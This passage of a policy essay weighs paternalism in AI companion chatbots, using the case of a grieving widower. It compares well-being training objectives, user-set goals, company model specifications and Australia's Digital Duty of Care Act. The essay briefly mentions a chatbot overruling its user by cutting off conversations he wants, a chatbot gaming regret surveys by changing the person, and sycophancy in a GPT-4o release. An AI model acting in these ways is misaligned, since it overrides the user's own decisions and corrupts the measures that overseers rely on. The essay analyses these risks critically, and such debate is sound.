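A company may also decide that something is good for its users because it is good for the company. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, describes how this happened with recommender systems. Once platforms recognised that clicks were a poor guide to people's longer-term interests, they began to optimise for "long-term value", but they mostly measured it by whether people kept using the platform. A company that sells AI companions could similarly persuade itself that a grieving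 man will be better off in the long term if he keeps subscribing.

Even honest developers would have to decide what well-being is. A hedonist would count the man's comfort and sleep in the chatbot's favour. On an objective list theory that includes close relationships, the lost calls to his sister might outweigh both, even if he didn't miss them. Denton and colleagues add that standards of well-being differ between cultures. Whoever writes the training objective chooses a standard for every user, most of whom will never know which one.

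If the developers got all of this right, the man could still say that how he gets through the night is his own business. Taking the decision away from him would be disrespectful even if he slept better, much as drugging Freud against his wishes would have been. This part of the objection has less force when the user is a child or the request would harm someone else, and it doesn't apply when the man has asked for the help.

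### Overruling, helping and setting a default

If the chatbot stops at midnight whatever the man says, because its developers think he should manage without it, it overrules him. But if he told it in June that he wanted to sleep without it by Christmas, and it now talks a little less each week, it is carrying out his plan. Laukkonen and colleagues call the first "technocratic imposition" and the second "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to help them act on their higher-order goals.

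However, consent can go out of date. By November the man may have changed his mind, and a chatbot that held him to his June plan would then be overruling him. If he asks at noon for a midnight cut-off and at midnight for another half hour, it may also be unclear which request to follow. One compromise is to let him cancel the plan whenever he likes, with the change taking effect the next day.

In 2003 the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended libertarian paternalism, which they later popularised as nudging. A nudge changes how a choice is presented in order to steer people towards what they would judge better for themselves. It does not forbid any option or make one much harder to choose. The best-known nudge is a default, which applies unless the person changes it. When American employers enrolled new staff in a retirement plan unless they declined, far more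 of the staff saved. Sunstein and Thaler also argued that some steering is unavoidable, since a cafeteria has to put some dish first.

For the man, a default might end the conversation after 45 minutes unless he had changed the setting. Defaults work largely because people leave them alone, which is also worrying, because if 90% of users kept the limit, that wouldn't show that 90% wanted one. The limit hardly restricts him if he can lift it with one tap, but it is close to a ban if he has to go through six menus while half asleep.

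### Engagement ranking is also a choice made for users

Developers who leave an objective unchanged are still making decisions for users. When X's engineers gave a predicted reply ten times the weight of a predicted like, they decided what users would see first without asking them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that training chatbots on immediate approval already settles how far ahead to look (to the end of the reply), whose interests count (the current user's) and what role the chatbot plays (a concierge, who complies unless a safety rule forbids it). Developers don't have to defend these decisions because they don't look like decisions.

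This reply shows that engagement isn't a neutral objective, but it doesn't show that a well-being objective respects people as much as engagement does. A ranker that maximises watch time steers people for the company's benefit, but nobody has to claim to know what is good for them, and some people would rather have a company sell to them than try to improve them. Engagement also falls when people leave, whereas a developer who is sure that a stricter chatbot is good for the man can dismiss his leaving as a sign that he needed it.

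Any person or institution that decides whether to overrule someone's preferences could be wrong. The main proposals differ in who decides, what they measure and how someone could game the measure.

| Proposal | Who decides | Measure | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for well-being | Developers, with some choice for users | Regret, progress and life satisfaction, weeks later | Change what people regret |
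| User-set goals | The user | Whether the system serves the stated goal | Suggest convenient goals or hide the controls |
| Company standards | The company | Whether answers fit a written text | Write vaguely or leave out the awkward tests |
| Legal duties | Parliament, a minister and a regulator | Whether companies offer choices and assess risks | Comply with an option that few people will want |

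### Training for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues want every provider to offer at least one mode that it trains and tests for long-term well-being. Users would have to switch this mode on, could ask it to act as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, and could always overrule it. Days or weeks later, the provider would ask users who had agreed to be contacted whether they regretted what they did or had made progress towards their goals. It could also use established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

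Developers can learn little from an answer that arrives three weeks later about which of several hundred replies helped. The least demanding remedy in the paper is to score each reply for qualities that psychologists link to well-being, such as whether it invites the user to consider someone else's point of view. A more demanding one is to train a model that predicts the outcome partway through a conversation, and to reward each reply for the change in that prediction. If the predicted outcome goes from 5 to 3 and then to 6, the two replies receive −2 and +3. These add up to the overall change of 1, so the chatbot can't get extra reward by making things worse and then repairing them. The most demanding is to compare whole conversations by their results. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that better prediction doesn't determine which outcome developers should aim for.

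They also suggest that a well-being mode should watch for patterns such as disrupted sleep or growing dependence on the chatbot, then slow the conversation down, point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different mode. Asking is much safer than cutting people off, because any detector makes mistakes. Suppose 5% of people who talk to the chatbot every night are becoming dependent, and the detector classifies 90% of each group correctly. Among 1,000 users, it flags 45 of the 50 who are becoming dependent and 95 of the 950 who aren't, so about two thirds of the people it flags aren't becoming dependent. A question would irritate them for a moment, while a forced cut-off might keep the man from sleeping.

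Denton and colleagues share the aim but propose a research programme rather than a product. They divide well-being into cognitive capacity, social health, emotional well-being, and identity and agency, and describe how an immediate benefit in each can lead to later harm. They cite a year-long study in which cancer specialists who used AI became more productive at first but gradually lost expertise. The man's relief would count under emotional well-being and his calls to his sister under social health, but they offer no way to weigh one against the other. They acknowledge that both are difficult to measure, because diaries and repeated surveys are hard to run on a large scale, a chatbot is only one influence on a person's life, and the findings usually come too late to affect how developers train the model.

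Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want individuals and communities to choose the goals a system pursues, with many centres of oversight instead of one. Some people could pick a system that simply follows instructions, and others one that holds them to their longer-term aims. This answers much of the objection from paternalism, but it may do little for the people who would benefit most from the second kind of system, because the man could again choose the chatbot that talks all night.

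All three papers argue for well-being as a target without training a model on it. Anderson and colleagues cite an experiment by Lennart Luettgau and others in which people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice but were no better off. That result shows why a new objective might be worth trying, but it doesn't show that one would work. Regret is also easier to game than it looks, because a chatbot can reduce it by changing the person. If the man prefers the chatbot to his sister after six months, he will truthfully report no regret.

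### Goals and controls that users set

Researchers have tested user-set goals more than the other proposals. The experiments by Khambatta and colleagues and by Popowski and colleagues had encouraging results, but both teams took their measurements in only a single session, and neither used a companion chatbot.

Under this approach the man might say that he wants to be asleep by midnight and to speak to his sister every Sunday. The chatbot could then talk to him on Saturday night and remind him on Sunday to ring her, without imposing anything on him. A company could still influence the goal, as the interviewer did in Popowski and colleagues' study. If the chatbot proposed "feeling less alone", he might adopt a goal that another hour of conversation would serve. Many people, probably including a grieving man at eleven at night, wouldn't set a goal at all, since few use the controls that platforms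 already offer.

### Written company standards

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In an October 2025 revision of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to support people's ties with others and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and warns against moralising and paternalism.

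A chatbot that followed either document would probably talk to the man tonight and, before long, ask about the other people in his life. Anthropic's test is close to a test of informed preference, with the model judging what he would endorse. That protects him more than a rule against late conversations would, but the model has to guess what he would endorse from what he types.

A written standard also needs a test that can stop a release. The Model Spec already ruled out sycophancy when OpenAI released its GPT-4o update without testing for it. Companies can much more easily check whether a model's answers follow the standard than whether the standard is good for people. Checking whether it is good for people would need the long follow-up that Denton and colleagues find so hard to run. The company that writes the standard can also change it, for example if a more candid chatbot loses users.

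### Australia's digital duty of care

Australia has moved part of the decision into law. The Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026) announced in September that social media platforms would have to ask users to choose their default feed, either content that an algorithm recommends or posts from the friends and creators they follow. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The wider duty takes effect after 12 months, and the detailed rules on feeds are still to come.

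GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the choice given to users determines which accounts supply the posts, but not the order in which they appear. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, had described the plan as a switch to chronological defaults. Unless the rules forbid it, a platform could rank posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement and still comply. The main change is that a user's choice will last. At present, a service can offer a feed of followed accounts but return people to recommendations at every visit.

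The law requires platforms to ask adults, where Sunstein and Thaler would usually set a default. Pearlman's *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (2026) reports that most experts would have preferred algorithmic feeds to be off unless people turned them on. An Irish bill takes that approach to video platforms and would ban recommendations based on profiling unless an adult had opted in, according to People Before Profit's *Online Safety (Recommender Algorithms) Bill 2025 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). Asking seems more respectful than setting a default, and it is safer if Instagram is right that satisfaction falls without ranking. But it also lets the platform influence the answer through the wording of the notification.

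The law is openly paternalistic about children. Services, including chatbots, must protect under-18s from design features with "negative behavioural impacts". The Australian Government's September draft, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), listed recommenders, endless feeds, view or follower counts, expiring posts, and services that offer some of these features only to account holders. Under the draft, these features "are taken to have" those impacts, so a regulator wouldn't need to show that a particular recommender had harmed anyone. The Minister could add to the list after seeking the online safety regulator's advice.

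The worries about developers therefore apply to ministers too. The opposition objected in a statement, the Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, that the draft left too much power with the Communications Minister. Its leader, Angus Taylor, called the bill "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins in 2028. His promise shows one advantage of a law over a training objective, which is that people can read the law and vote out the government that wrote it. The government can also enforce the law against companies that would rather not comply, and a court can impose a penalty of up to 5% of a company's worldwide turnover or A$109.2 million, whichever is more.

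Nobody yet knows whether Australia's law will make people better off. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that platforms will have to write annual risk assessments, but a risk assessment does not measure well-being. Earlier experiments with chronological feeds are only a rough guide, because their participants did not choose to switch feeds, whereas Australians will make that choice themselves.

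The choice of feed won't affect the widower, because his chatbot has no feed. The wider duty covers chatbots, but the company would have to act only if his conversations posed a foreseeable risk of serious harm, and they don't obviously do so, since he sleeps better. If a fifteen-year-old made the same request, the company would have to consider whether a companion that talks until its user falls asleep is an addictive feature. The draft's list of such features was written with feeds in mind and doesn't clearly include this one, so the answer may depend on what the Minister adds.
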